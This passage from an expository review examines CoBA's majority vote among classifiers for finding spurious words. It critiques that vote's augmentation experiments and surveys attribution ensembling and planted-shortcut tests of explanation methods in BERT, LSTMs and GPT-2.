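Similar pretraining also makes the models' votes less independent. BERT-base and BERT-large learned from the same books and Wikipedia articles, and the larger text collections used for RoBERTa and BART include the same kinds of material. Three of CoBA's five models (BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT) are versions of BERT, enough for a majority. In the invented vote, these three models alone made "movie" principal.

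If the three BERTs always listed the same words, the other two models would never affect the outcome. A quirk of BERT with a probability of 0.2 would then become principal 20% of the time instead of 6%. Requiring four votes would reduce this to 7%, because at least one of the other models would have to agree. The real BERT models are not that similar, but without their pairwise overlap we can't tell how close the committee is to this extreme.

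Different architectures do share shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) presents an automated search for spurious features that checks each candidate by removing it from texts and measuring the change in the model's prediction. Of the ten candidates tested on MNLI, an inference dataset similar to SNLI but with texts from many domains, six affected both BERT and RoBERTa, and three affected only BERT. A rule that looks for disagreement between these two models could find only the last three.

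Some of the shared features aren't words. The strongest effects on MNLI came from word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis. Removing the overlap lowered the probability of the label "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points. This shortcut doesn't depend on any single word, so a vote on lists of words can't identify it, whether or not the models agree.

### How many words would win by chance

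Five random lists also produce majorities. In a 20-word sentence, each word has a 25% chance of being in a random top five, and so a 10.4% chance of getting three or more votes. On average, about two words per sentence become principal by chance, about 13 become spurious, and about five get no votes.

In a review of 230 different words, each word has a probability of only 0.022 of being on a given list, so about one principal word appears by chance in every 44 reviews. But the 25 votes fall almost entirely on different words, so the majority vote labels about 24 words per review "spurious".

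| Random top-5 lists from five models | 20-word sentence | 230-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Principal words (3 or more votes) | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Principal words (4 or more votes) | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Spurious words (1 or 2 votes) | 13.2 | 23.9 |

A majority is therefore good evidence of agreement in an IMDB review but weak evidence in an SST-2 sentence. It is weaker still if the models have only learned to ignore function words. If ten of the 20 words are function words and each model picks five of the other ten at random, an average of five words will get a majority.

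The "spurious" label is hard to trust in either case, because a word needs only one vote to receive it, and noise in an attribution method can put almost any word in fifth place on one list. The rule as described uses one trained model per architecture. Training several models per architecture and counting only the words that appear consistently in their lists could reduce this problem.

### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

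A top-five list also discards much of each model's ranking. Suppose all five models rank "refreshing" sixth in a 20-word sentence, while three rank "the" first and two rank it last. "The" becomes principal with three votes, and "refreshing" gets none. The Borda count, an older voting method, gives a word one point for every word ranked below it. "Refreshing" then gets 5 × 14 = 70 points and "the" gets 3 × 19 = 57.

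Another option is to average the attributions themselves. The largest test of this is in image classification. In *Cross-model consensus of explanations and beyond for image classification models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) formed one committee of 81 networks trained on ImageNet, a general image collection, and another of 85 networks that identify bird species. They computed attributions with LIME, which scores patches of an image, and SmoothGrad, which scores pixels.

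For SmoothGrad, they rescaled each network's scores to run from 0 to 1 and took the mean. For LIME, the combined score of patch $k$ was

$$c_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{L_{jk}^2}{\lVert L_j\rVert},$$

where $L_{jk}$ is the score that network $j$ gives the patch and $\lVert L_j\rVert$ is the overall size of that network's scores. Squaring removes the sign, but it also gives the networks unequal influence. If one network's scores are all twice as large as another's, it contributes twice as much to the total.

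The bird photographs come with hand-drawn outlines, so Li and colleagues could check whether the highest scores fell on the bird. They used mean average precision, which is 1 if every part of the bird scores higher than every part of the background. With LIME, the committee's mean average precision was 0.704, compared with 0.643 for the best single network. With SmoothGrad, it was 0.818, compared with 0.798. Committees of about 15 networks did nearly as well as all 85.

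In this case, the features that many models share were mostly on the object, not in the background. But part of the improvement may come from how the test works. A network can recognize a species from its head alone, and an attribution that highlights only the head is then faithful but matches the bird's outline poorly. Averaging over networks that each use a different part, such as the head, wings or tail, covers more of the bird and so matches its outline better, even if no single attribution was wrong.

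The test also provides little evidence about shared shortcuts. Each photograph shows one main object, and Li and colleagues warn that the match may not hold for images with several objects or a complicated background. All the bird networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so their errors are probably not independent. If one species appeared only over water, many of the networks might learn to identify it by the water, and the average would then highlight the water.

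Li and colleagues interpret the average as an explanation of the data rather than of any one model, and argue that it can identify the features that are discriminative for the task. This is reasonable, but a discriminative feature can also be a shortcut, like "Spielberg" in film reviews.

They also found that networks whose attributions were closer to the average tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.81 on ImageNet and 0.91 on the birds when they used LIME. A minority vote may therefore come from a weaker model instead. However, the pattern did not hold among the 16 ImageNet networks of the ResNet family, so it is less useful for comparing similar models.

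### Voting across models and voting across methods

A vote can also combine several attribution methods on a single model, which tests whether that model relied on a word. If five of six methods rank "Nancy" highest for BERT-base, that is evidence that BERT-base relied on the name. If a single method ranks it highest for BERT-base but not for the other four models, the reliance may be peculiar to BERT-base, or the method may have made a mistake.

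All the methods describe the same network, so an outlier among them is more likely to be an error than an outlier among models, which can still be faithful. But the majority of methods can also be wrong. Several gradient methods gave high scores to punctuation in Kamp and colleagues' experiments, so a vote among many such methods could mark a full stop as important.

In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) combined three methods (integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation) on networks trained on tabular data. They point out that a plain mean can hide an important feature. If two methods give a feature a score of $v$ and the third gives it $-2v$, the mean is zero, even though the feature is relevant according to all three.

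They therefore average ranks instead of scores and add a penalty when the signs disagree:

$$a_j = \frac{\sum_l w_{lj}\,r_{lj}}{\sum_l w_{lj}}\,\bigl(1+0.15\,n_j\bigr).$$

Here $r_{lj}$ is the rank that method $l$ gives feature $j$, with 1 for the most important, and $n_j$ is the number of methods that disagree about the sign. A low result means the feature is important. The weight $w_{lj}$ is larger when a method's score for the feature is close to zero, which pushes features with negligible scores down the ranking.

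Suppose three equally weighted methods rank one feature 2, 2 and 1 and another 1, 1 and 3. Both features average 1.67. If one method disagrees about the sign of the first feature, that feature's score rises to 1.92, and the second feature ranks above it.

Vascotto and colleagues tested whether explanations are more stable, meaning that they change less when the input changes slightly, on inputs for which three different networks predict the same class. With realistic changes to the input, their method did better than the plain mean on four of the seven datasets that allowed the comparison and worse on the other three. The test measures only stability, not whether the network uses the top-ranked features.

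The sign penalty could also be useful across models. If one classifier counts "Nancy" as praise and another counts it as criticism, at least one of them has probably learned a coincidence. But the penalty would not help with a shared shortcut, because models that all treat "Spielberg" as praise give the name the same sign.

Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, presented at the ESANN conference in April 2026, examined when combining rankings works at all. Voting theory guarantees good results only under certain assumptions. The rankings must be independent, and each must be a noisy version of one true ranking $\pi^*$, with large errors exponentially less likely than small ones:

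$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two rankings and a larger $\gamma$ means less noise.

They applied ten attribution methods to image networks and combined the resulting rankings of image patches with the Borda count and three other voting methods. They then did the same after keeping only a top group of explanations that fitted the noise model. To judge a ranking, they hid its 20 most important patches and measured how well the network still performed. A lower score means that the ranking had found patches that the network needs. The results for a ResNet-18 network were:

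| Ranking | ImageNet | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Four voting methods, all ten explanations | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Four voting methods, after filtering | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.49 |

Filtered voting beat the best single method on both ImageNet and the skin images, whereas unfiltered voting was worse on ImageNet and about equal on the skin images. Xu and colleagues credit the noise model for the gain, but some of it may come from leaving out poor explanations. The improvement also depends on the measure. On a related score for whether the predicted class changes, where lower is again better, the best single method got 0.34 on ImageNet and the filtered votes got 0.37 to 0.43.

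The idea of a true ranking of words makes some sense for several methods applied to one network, at least if they define importance in similar ways. It makes less sense for several networks, which may actually rely on different words.

Xu and colleagues also tested independence across models. They trained networks on separate parts of a dataset and combined their explanations. The results did not differ meaningfully from those of networks trained on the same data, and they conclude that a lack of independence does little harm in practice. But separate parts of one dataset usually contain the same coincidences. If someone split a collection of film reviews into five parts, each would probably still include praise for Spielberg's films, and five classifiers trained on different parts could all vote for his name.

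## Training experiments that use the voted words

Jin and colleagues evaluated their vote by rewriting training texts according to the word labels and measuring whether classifiers trained on the new texts improved.

### From votes to new training texts

As with the Nancy Drew review, GPT-4o-mini splits each training text into triples, keeps those with spurious words and rewrites those with principal words to change the label. Many triples contain neither, and Jin and colleagues shuffle these and delete a few at random to vary the wording. They also swap gendered words, such as "woman" for "man", then add the rebuilt text to the training set alongside the original.

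This should weaken the link between a spurious word and a label by evening out how often the word appears with each label. Suppose 100 training reviews mention Spielberg and 80 of them are positive. If each review gets a counterpart with the opposite label that still mentions him, the name appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews and no longer predicts the label. If the rewriting removes the name, it still appears in 80 positive and 20 negative reviews.

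The vote matters less here than one might expect, because a name that no model lists usually survives too, in triples that stay unchanged, so its counts also even out. Even a name that most models list can survive, because GPT-4o-mini could turn "Spielberg | directs | brilliantly" into "Spielberg | directs | clumsily". It is hard to tell how often this happens, because Jin and colleagues publish their prompts for making triples and rebuilding texts, but not the prompt for changing the label.

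A genuine word mislabeled as "spurious" may do more harm, because it stays in the text when the text's label is reversed. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a negative IMDB review complains that the "time line is screwed up" and that the villain has no motivation. The rewritten review is labeled positive and calls the film great, but keeps both complaints. A human editor of the same review called the time line "accurate" instead. Jin and colleagues consider the leftover complaints an advantage, because they keep the new text close to the boundary between the two labels. But a classifier trained on such texts may also learn to treat "screwed up" as weaker evidence of a bad review than it is.

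### Accuracy on ordinary test data

Jin and colleagues compared CoBA with other ways of adding training texts. AugGPT asks a language model for paraphrases with the same label. AutoCAD, which Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, introduced, uses a single classifier to find the important words and a T5 language model to replace them so that the label changes. BERT-base had the following accuracies (in percent):

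| Training data | SST-2 | IMDB | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 92.8 | 91.5 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| With AugGPT | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 88.7 |
| With AutoCAD | 94.9 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| With CoBA, words chosen by a language model | 94.6 | 94.4 | 89.9 | 90.6 |
| With CoBA, words chosen by vote | 94.9 | 95.4 | 90.1 | 91.1 |

CoBA improved on the original data in every case, by 3.9 percentage points on IMDB and 8.7 on MNLI. It also helped DeBERTaV3, T5 and ModernBERT, the three other classifiers that Jin and colleagues trained.

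Higher accuracy on ordinary test data does not show that a classifier has dropped a shortcut. A classifier that stops relying on "Spielberg" should do no better on such data and may do slightly worse. As expected, adding AutoCAD texts in Wen and colleagues' experiments left BERT-base's accuracy on SST-2 almost unchanged (88.4% before, 88.2% after) but raised its accuracy on human-edited film reviews from 87.5% to 91.8%. CoBA's gains on ordinary tests probably have another cause, such as the greater amount and variety of training text.

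CoBA's MNLI result is also surprisingly high for BERT-base. In *UNMASK*, BERT-base scored about 84% on MNLI with several methods for reducing shortcuts, and the stronger RoBERTa-base scored about 87%. GPT-4o-mini writes CoBA's new examples, so BERT-base may be gaining some of GPT-4o-mini's ability at the task.

### Human-edited reviews

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) provide a better test for shortcuts in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of IMDB reviews without making unnecessary changes. For example, an edited review of a horror film still describes a horror film but gives the opposite verdict.

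A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews scored 80% on other original reviews and 51% on edited ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 87% on the edited reviews, and words such as "horror" and "romantic" no longer predicted the label. This result supports the principle behind CoBA, but in this experiment people decided which words to keep.

When Jin and colleagues used the human-edited IMDB test, BERT-base scored 52.3% without added texts, 86.1% with AutoCAD and 87.2% with CoBA. On the human-edited SNLI test, the scores were 70.2%, 75.6% and 75.8%.

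The IMDB baseline of 52.3% is barely above guessing and doesn't fit other results for BERT. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on 1,700 ordinary reviews and got 82.2% on the edited ones. With 19,000 ordinary reviews they got 88.3%, which is higher than CoBA's score, so CoBA would show no improvement over a baseline near 88%. Jin and colleagues don't explain why their baseline is so low.

CoBA's lead over AutoCAD is also small. The edited test set has 488 reviews, so a difference of 1.1 percentage points is about five reviews.

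Human editing also doesn't expose every shortcut. Some crowd workers changed the rating in the text, for example from "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". A classifier that uses only ratings would classify such a review correctly both before and after editing.

### Reviews from other sources

Jin and colleagues also trained a classifier on IMDB and tested it on SST-2 and Yelp reviews. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text of one kind gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text of another kind, so 50% is chance. On SST-2, CoBA raised the AUROC from 63.2% to 83.2%, but AugGPT's paraphrases, which involve no vote and no change of label, raised it to 83.0%. On Yelp, CoBA raised it from 61.2% to 74.0%, and AugGPT raised it to 71.6%.

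It is unclear which two kinds of text these figures compare. If they are positive and negative reviews, the AUROC measures how well the classifier recognizes sentiment in unfamiliar texts. But Jin and colleagues copied the result for one competing method, ReAct, from *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023), which compares texts from the training source with texts from elsewhere. In that benchmark, a high AUROC means that the classifier's confidence can be used to identify texts from an unfamiliar source, but it doesn't show whether the classifier labels those texts correctly.

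The low baselines fit the second meaning, detection of unfamiliar texts, better. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT labeled 85% of Yelp reviews correctly after training on only 3,400 IMDB reviews, so an AUROC of 61.2% would be very poor for sentiment. If the figures do measure detection of unfamiliar texts, CoBA's 83.2% is unremarkable, because the confidence of an ordinary RoBERTa-base classifier trained on IMDB already gave 85.3% for SST-2 in Baran and colleagues' benchmark.

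### How much does the vote contribute?

The closest test of the vote is a version of CoBA in which a language model chooses the principal and spurious words instead. For BERT-base on IMDB, this version scored 94.4%, compared with 95.4% for the vote and 91.5% without added texts, so it achieved about three-quarters of the vote's improvement.

The vote's advantage is smaller still across all four classifiers and four datasets. The vote did better than the language model in ten of the 16 cases, equally well in two and worse in four. CoBA improved accuracy by an average of 3.9 points with the vote and 3.5 with the language model. The vote was never better for ModernBERT, the newest classifier.

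Jin and colleagues also varied the number of models on the committee:

| Dataset | One model | Three models | Five models | Seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| IMDB | 93.5 | 93.1 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

They conclude that five is a good choice, but a committee of one is not a clean baseline for voting. Every word on its list automatically has a majority, so the only spurious words are those added by hand, and CoBA protects no triples because of them. Going from one model to five therefore changes both which models choose the principal words and whether CoBA protects any triples.

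Three models are enough for a real vote, but they did no better than one. On SST-2, the committees of one and three both did worse than training without added texts (92.8%). Seven models did worse than five on both datasets. It is unclear why a vote would start to help only at five models and then help less at seven. The choice of models could explain this, but Jin and colleagues don't list the members of the other committees.

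A similar comparison varied the number of words each model can nominate. Five was again the best. On IMDB, the scores were 92.2% with one word, 91.7% with three, 95.4% with five, 94.9% with ten and 92.8% with twenty. The scores for five models and five words are the same as in the main results, so if Jin and colleagues chose these settings because of those scores, the main results are somewhat too favorable.

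When each model nominates twenty words, the vote can barely distinguish between words on SST-2. The texts average fewer than ten words in Baran and colleagues' copy of the dataset, so in most of them every model would nominate every word, making all the words principal and none spurious. CoBA still scored 93.5%, above the 92.8% without added texts. Even with five nominations per model, random lists would give a majority to half the words in a ten-word text.

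### Two readings of the ablation

In another experiment on IMDB, Jin and colleagues switched two parts of the procedure on and off:

| Swap gendered words | Shuffle triples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 94.9 |
| No | Yes | 95.7 |
| Yes | No | 92.9 |
| Yes | Yes | 95.4 |

The CoBA paper describes the first row as rebuilding the text from its triples "without any modifications". Taken literally, this means GPT-4o-mini only paraphrased the review and the label stayed the same. Paraphrasing would then account for 3.4 of the 3.9 points CoBA gained on IMDB. Shuffling the triples would bring accuracy to 95.7%, higher than the full method, without any vote. On this reading, the vote did not measurably improve accuracy.

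The phrase could also mean that they made neither of the two modifications in the table but still used the vote to change the label. All four rows would then use the vote, so the experiment would provide no evidence about the vote itself. The 3.4 points would be the combined effect of the vote, the changed labels and the rewriting.

The second reading seems somewhat more likely, because AugGPT's paraphrases reached only 92.2% on IMDB and a plain rebuild from triples would have to do much better than that. On either reading, shuffling helped and swapping gendered words on its own hurt.

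Variety could therefore explain much of CoBA's success. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) also allowed larger changes than the usual minimal edits when rewriting texts to have the opposite sentiment. Training on these texts improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and in some settings worked better than training on human-edited texts.

### Missing controls

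Jin and colleagues report no repeated runs or margins of error. Differences between seeds can be small in plain fine-tuning. When Baran and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on IMDB five times, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But CoBA's results also depend on the training of the committee and on random choices in the rewriting, so we can't tell whether a one-point advantage for the vote would recur without repeating the whole procedure.

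These experiments also don't check the word labels directly. People could sort a sample of the voted words into genuine words and shortcuts, as two people did for Wang and Culotta. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) proposes another test, which adds noise to selected words in the training texts. If the selected words determine the label, noise in them should lower accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, while noise in the other words should improve accuracy on unfamiliar data.

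Wen and colleagues checked AutoCAD in both ways. On SNLI, the words their classifier selected agreed only moderately with the words people had marked (F1 score of 0.46). Masking the selected words in the training data lowered accuracy much more than masking the other words, on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

The most useful missing experiment is a control that chooses the principal and spurious words in each text at random, keeping the number of each the same and leaving the rest of CoBA unchanged. If the resulting classifiers were as good as CoBA's, the vote would be unnecessary.

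A comparison in the AutoCAD paper suggests that replacing words at random can also work well. With ten new texts per original, FlipDA, a similar method that replaces random parts of a text, raised BERT-base's average accuracy on six difficult inference tests from 60.4% to 66.4%. AutoCAD raised it to 70.9%, so FlipDA gave more than half of AutoCAD's improvement. The two methods also differ in how they train the text generator and filter its output, so the remaining 4.5 points may not all come from better word choice.

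### Other methods and the limits of CoBA

AutoCAD relies on one classifier, which learns from the same data and so may pick up the same shortcuts. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and use only texts that the classifier labels correctly. They also discard a rewritten text if the classifier doesn't give it the intended label. Jin and colleagues don't describe such a filter for CoBA.

C2L, which Choi and colleagues published in 2022, also makes a collective decision, but according to Jin and colleagues, it uses a single model on several rewritten versions of a text. More versions could reduce random errors in that model's judgments, but they wouldn't correct a shortcut that the model has learned. CoBA's committee can correct a shortcut that one model has learned if the others haven't.

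Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a majority may override a more robust single model. They also acknowledge that triples lose some of a text's meaning, that the rewriting may create new spurious patterns, and that they didn't extensively evaluate the accuracy of the triples or the rebuilt texts. The vote may work less well for other kinds of bias or other subjects.

In a test of gender bias, further training on IMDB with CoBA texts brought BERT-base to 51.4 on StereoSet, a stereotype benchmark where 50 is the ideal score, compared with 58.6 without them. For this experiment, the researchers added a published list of hand-picked gendered words to the spurious set, so the improvement doesn't show that a vote can find such words.

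No follow-up to CoBA seems to have tested the vote by late 2026. The closest related work is *UNMASK*, from August 2026, which searched SST-2 and IMDB and found ten features in each that were strongly associated with a label. Of these 20 features, 13 were common enough to test, and BERT-base relied on none of those 13. Removing a feature while preserving the text's meaning changed the predicted probability by less than one percentage point on average, and retraining to reduce reliance on the features left accuracy on IMDB at about 92%.

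*UNMASK* explains that these features were sentiment words, which are associated with the label because they express it. The result comes from one training run, and the search covers only features that a language model proposes and a simple true-or-false rule can detect, so BERT-base may still rely on shortcuts in film reviews, including names such as "Spielberg".

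## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the data

No one knows for certain whether BERT-base relied on "Nancy", so we can't say whether an attribution that ranks the name first is right. Researchers get around this problem by planting a shortcut, a token that predicts the label. They confirm that the trained model relies on it, then check whether attributions rank it first. Sarpong and Commey consider such tests important because the words that people mark as evidence don't show what the model used.

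### Planted tokens in BERT and an LSTM

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) begins with an SST-2 sentence that mentions Eastwood. For one BERT classifier, the gradient's L2 norm gave the name the highest score in the sentence, while LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked names to a label could not tell from these scores whether it had.

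They then trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM on SST-2, IMDB and a set of toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments. Each training set contained one of three planted shortcuts:

- **Single token:** the presence of one token decides the label.
- **Token in context:** a token decides the label only if a second special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** two tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

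Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, illustrate an ordered pair with the nonsense words "zeroa" and "onea". The text "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" is labeled negative because "zeroa" comes before "onea". Without "onea", the text keeps its original positive label. Real shortcuts can also span several words, such as the rating "3 out of 10".

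The planted tokens were new to the models' vocabularies, so they had no earlier meaning. The added texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that one token alone did not reliably indicate the label.

To confirm that the models relied on the shortcuts, the researchers tested them on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Models trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% of these right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts.

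They scored each attribution method by its precision. If the shortcut in text $x$ consists of the $k$ tokens $G(x)$, the precision over a test set $D$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}.$$

For a single token, this is the share of texts in which the token ranks first. For a pair, a method that always finds one of the two tokens and misses the other scores 0.5. The results for two of the shortcuts on SST-2 were:

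| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

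The placeholder is BERT's mask token or the LSTM's token for unknown words.

A method that works well on one architecture can fail on the other. Averaged over all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, the gradient's L2 norm has a precision of 0.98 on BERT and 0.61 on the LSTM, while gradient times input has 0.44 on BERT and 0.82 on the LSTM. Of these methods, LIME differs least between the two architectures, with 0.83 on BERT and 0.85 on the LSTM.

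Small choices within a method matter as much. When Bastings and colleagues reduced each token's gradient in BERT to its mean instead of its L2 norm, precision for the single-token shortcut on SST-2 fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. With the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, integrated gradients did no better on BERT than gradient times input. On toxic comments, LIME's precision for the single-token shortcut in BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 perturbed copies to 0.98 with 1,000.

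The success of plain gradients on BERT is surprising, since Zafar and colleagues found them worse than SHAP and integrated gradients at locating the words that decide BERT's label. The two results may be compatible, because the L2 norm ignores whether a word counts for or against the label. This matters in an ordinary review but not when a single planted token decides the label.

Bastings and colleagues report a single training run for each result, so small differences between methods may not replicate. A nonsense token that always predicts the label is also easier to find than "Spielberg", which predicts it only sometimes.

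### A vote that uses one method for every model

These results are a problem for a majority vote among different architectures. Suppose three BERTs and two LSTMs all rely on the single token planted in SST-2, and each model votes only for the word that gradient times input scores highest. Both LSTMs always vote for the token, but each BERT does so only 29% of the time. If the BERTs' misses are independent, the token gets a majority in 64% of sentences.

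The token would always get a majority with three LSTMs and two BERTs, but in only 15% of the sentences with five BERTs. All the models rely on the token in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how well the method works on them. When a word that all the models rely on doesn't get a majority, the vote may label it "spurious", which is correct for a shortcut but wrong for a genuine word.

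A top-five list can include a shortcut token that isn't ranked first. On toxic comments, the L2 norm put the single token first in only 37% of the LSTM's texts, but on average a reader had to go only two places down the ranking to find it. For the two-token shortcuts, finding both tokens meant going 13 to 26 places down.

CoBA's committee contains only transformers, so the mismatch may be smaller than between BERT and an LSTM. But Bastings and colleagues tested no transformer other than BERT, so their results can't confirm this. Anyone using such a committee could first plant a token and then choose, for each model, a method that finds it.

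### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a more realistic shortcut. They replaced actors' names in short excerpts from IMDB reviews so that one actor, such as Tom Hanks, appeared only in positive training reviews and another, such as Nicolas Cage, only in negative ones. They picked the actors arbitrarily. They trained GPT-2, an older language model, to classify the excerpts as positive or negative.

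In the main experiment, each actor appeared in about 0.3% of the roughly 25,000 training reviews, and those 75 or so reviews were enough to create a shortcut. Putting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find out where GPT-2 processes the names. They ran the model on a review with the planted name and on the same review with a random name. They then copied one component's internal values from the second run into the first and measured how much the model's preference for one label over the other changed. The largest effects came from a few attention heads in the last layers, especially head 2 in layer 11. This head attends more to planted names than to random ones, and its output pushes the prediction toward the associated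 label. The head depends mainly on the feed-forward layers, particularly the first, which seem to retrieve what the model has learned about the name.

These components account for much, but not all, of the shortcut. Replacing a random name with the "negative" actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 19.5 points. Copying only the values from the first feed-forward layer through these heads into reviews with the random name lowered it by 11 points.

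Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into an attribution method, head-based token attribution. It first selects the set $H$ of heads whose outputs clearly favor one label. The score of token $i$ is then

$$s_i = \sum_{(l,h)\in H} A^{(l,h)}_{T,i}\;\mathrm{LD}\!\left(x_i^{\,l-1}\,W_{VO}^{(l,h)}\right).$$

Here $A^{(l,h)}_{T,i}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives token $i$ from the final position $T$, where GPT-2 produces its answer. The vector $x_i^{\,l-1}$ is the token's representation entering that layer, and $W_{VO}^{(l,h)}$ converts it into what the head would pass on. LD measures how much the result favors one label over the other. A token scores highly only if a head both attends to it and extracts label information from it. Attention weights alone don't show whether the head extracts that information.

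To compare methods, they scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the "negative" actor and once with a random name. A good method should score the planted name clearly higher than the random one. By AUROC, head-based attribution and LIME did about equally well, and both beat integrated gradients. Head-based attribution separated the two groups of scores by more standard deviations, which would make it easier to choose a cutoff without knowing which names were planted. It also needs only one pass through the model, whereas LIME needs at least a thousand.

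Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 with the selected heads switched off. Switching them off hardly changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors. This is good evidence that the heads carry much of the shortcut. In reviews without planted names, the method also gave high scores to the "10" in "4/10" and, in one negative review, to part of the name "Tarantino". The name may be a natural shortcut, but there is no known answer to check this against.

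The method could still make a vote give the wrong answer. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that if GPT-2 has processed a sentence properly, it may store the result at the final full stop, and the method would then rate the full stop as important. They tested only GPT-2 and only actors' names.

### Shortcuts nobody has named in advance

Bastings and colleagues knew which token to look for, but a developer usually doesn't, and CoBA is supposed to find shortcuts without that information. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this harder case with images. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the images of one class.

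Researchers who knew what to look for could usually see the tag highlighted in the attributions. On hand X-rays, four gradient-based methods produced attributions with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map of the tag, where 1 means identical. But the same methods also highlighted the tag for networks that did not rely on it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

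A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the attributions of flawed and sound networks on such images. They concluded that attributions don't reliably reveal the flaw, but their evidence is less clear. For three of the four methods on hand X-rays, the similarity between the two networks' attributions was only 0.35 to 0.39, which the researchers call weak. So the attributions did differ, though those of two sound networks with different seeds might differ as much.

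They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who saw SmoothGrad attributions gave the flawed classifier a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts. Those who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4. The attributions may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier.

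A text shortcut can be just as easy to miss. If an actor's name appears in 0.3% of reviews, a random sample of 100 reviews has about a one-in-four chance of including it. CoBA avoids this problem by processing every training text, but it can label so many words in a long review "spurious" that a developer could still overlook the name.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that attributions may contain signs of a shortcut even when people can't see those signs. They trained 200 networks to recognize simple shapes, 100 on data with a planted artifact and 100 on data without it. A second classifier then learned to tell from a single attribution map whether the network behind it relied on the artifact. It was trained on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested on maps from the other 30. The divergence score is this classifier's accuracy,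 so 0.5 is chance.

With integrated gradients, the scores were 0.72 to 0.83 on dSprites, a set of flat shapes, and 0.99 to 1.00 on 3dshapes, a set of rendered solids. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images that had no artifact and belonged to unaffected classes, though people would see nothing suspicious in the maps for those images.

The reply shows that attributions contain information about a planted shortcut, but not how to find an unknown one. The classifier learned from 140 networks whose flaws Cardozo and colleagues already knew, and the test networks had the same flaw. Someone who suspects an unknown shortcut in film reviews has no such networks to train a classifier on. Still, the result is another reason not to reduce a model's attributions to the top five words.

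### Features that attract high scores in every model

The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues reported may mean that attributions highlight a feature because it stands out, not because the model relies on it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (February 2026) tested this with a faint watermark on pictures of cats and dogs. In one training set, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it predicted the label. In another, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and a third set had no watermarks.

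The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The attributions barely reflected this. With all five methods tested, pixels in the watermarked area got roughly twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent, whatever the network had learned. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, while whether it had predicted the label in training explained only 2% to 3%.

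Clark and colleagues then reversed the brightness scale, so that bright pixels had small values instead of large ones. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well. But with three of the five methods, including integrated gradients in networks that had seen watermarks in training, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. This is probably partly because integrated gradients with a zero baseline tend to give large scores to large input values.

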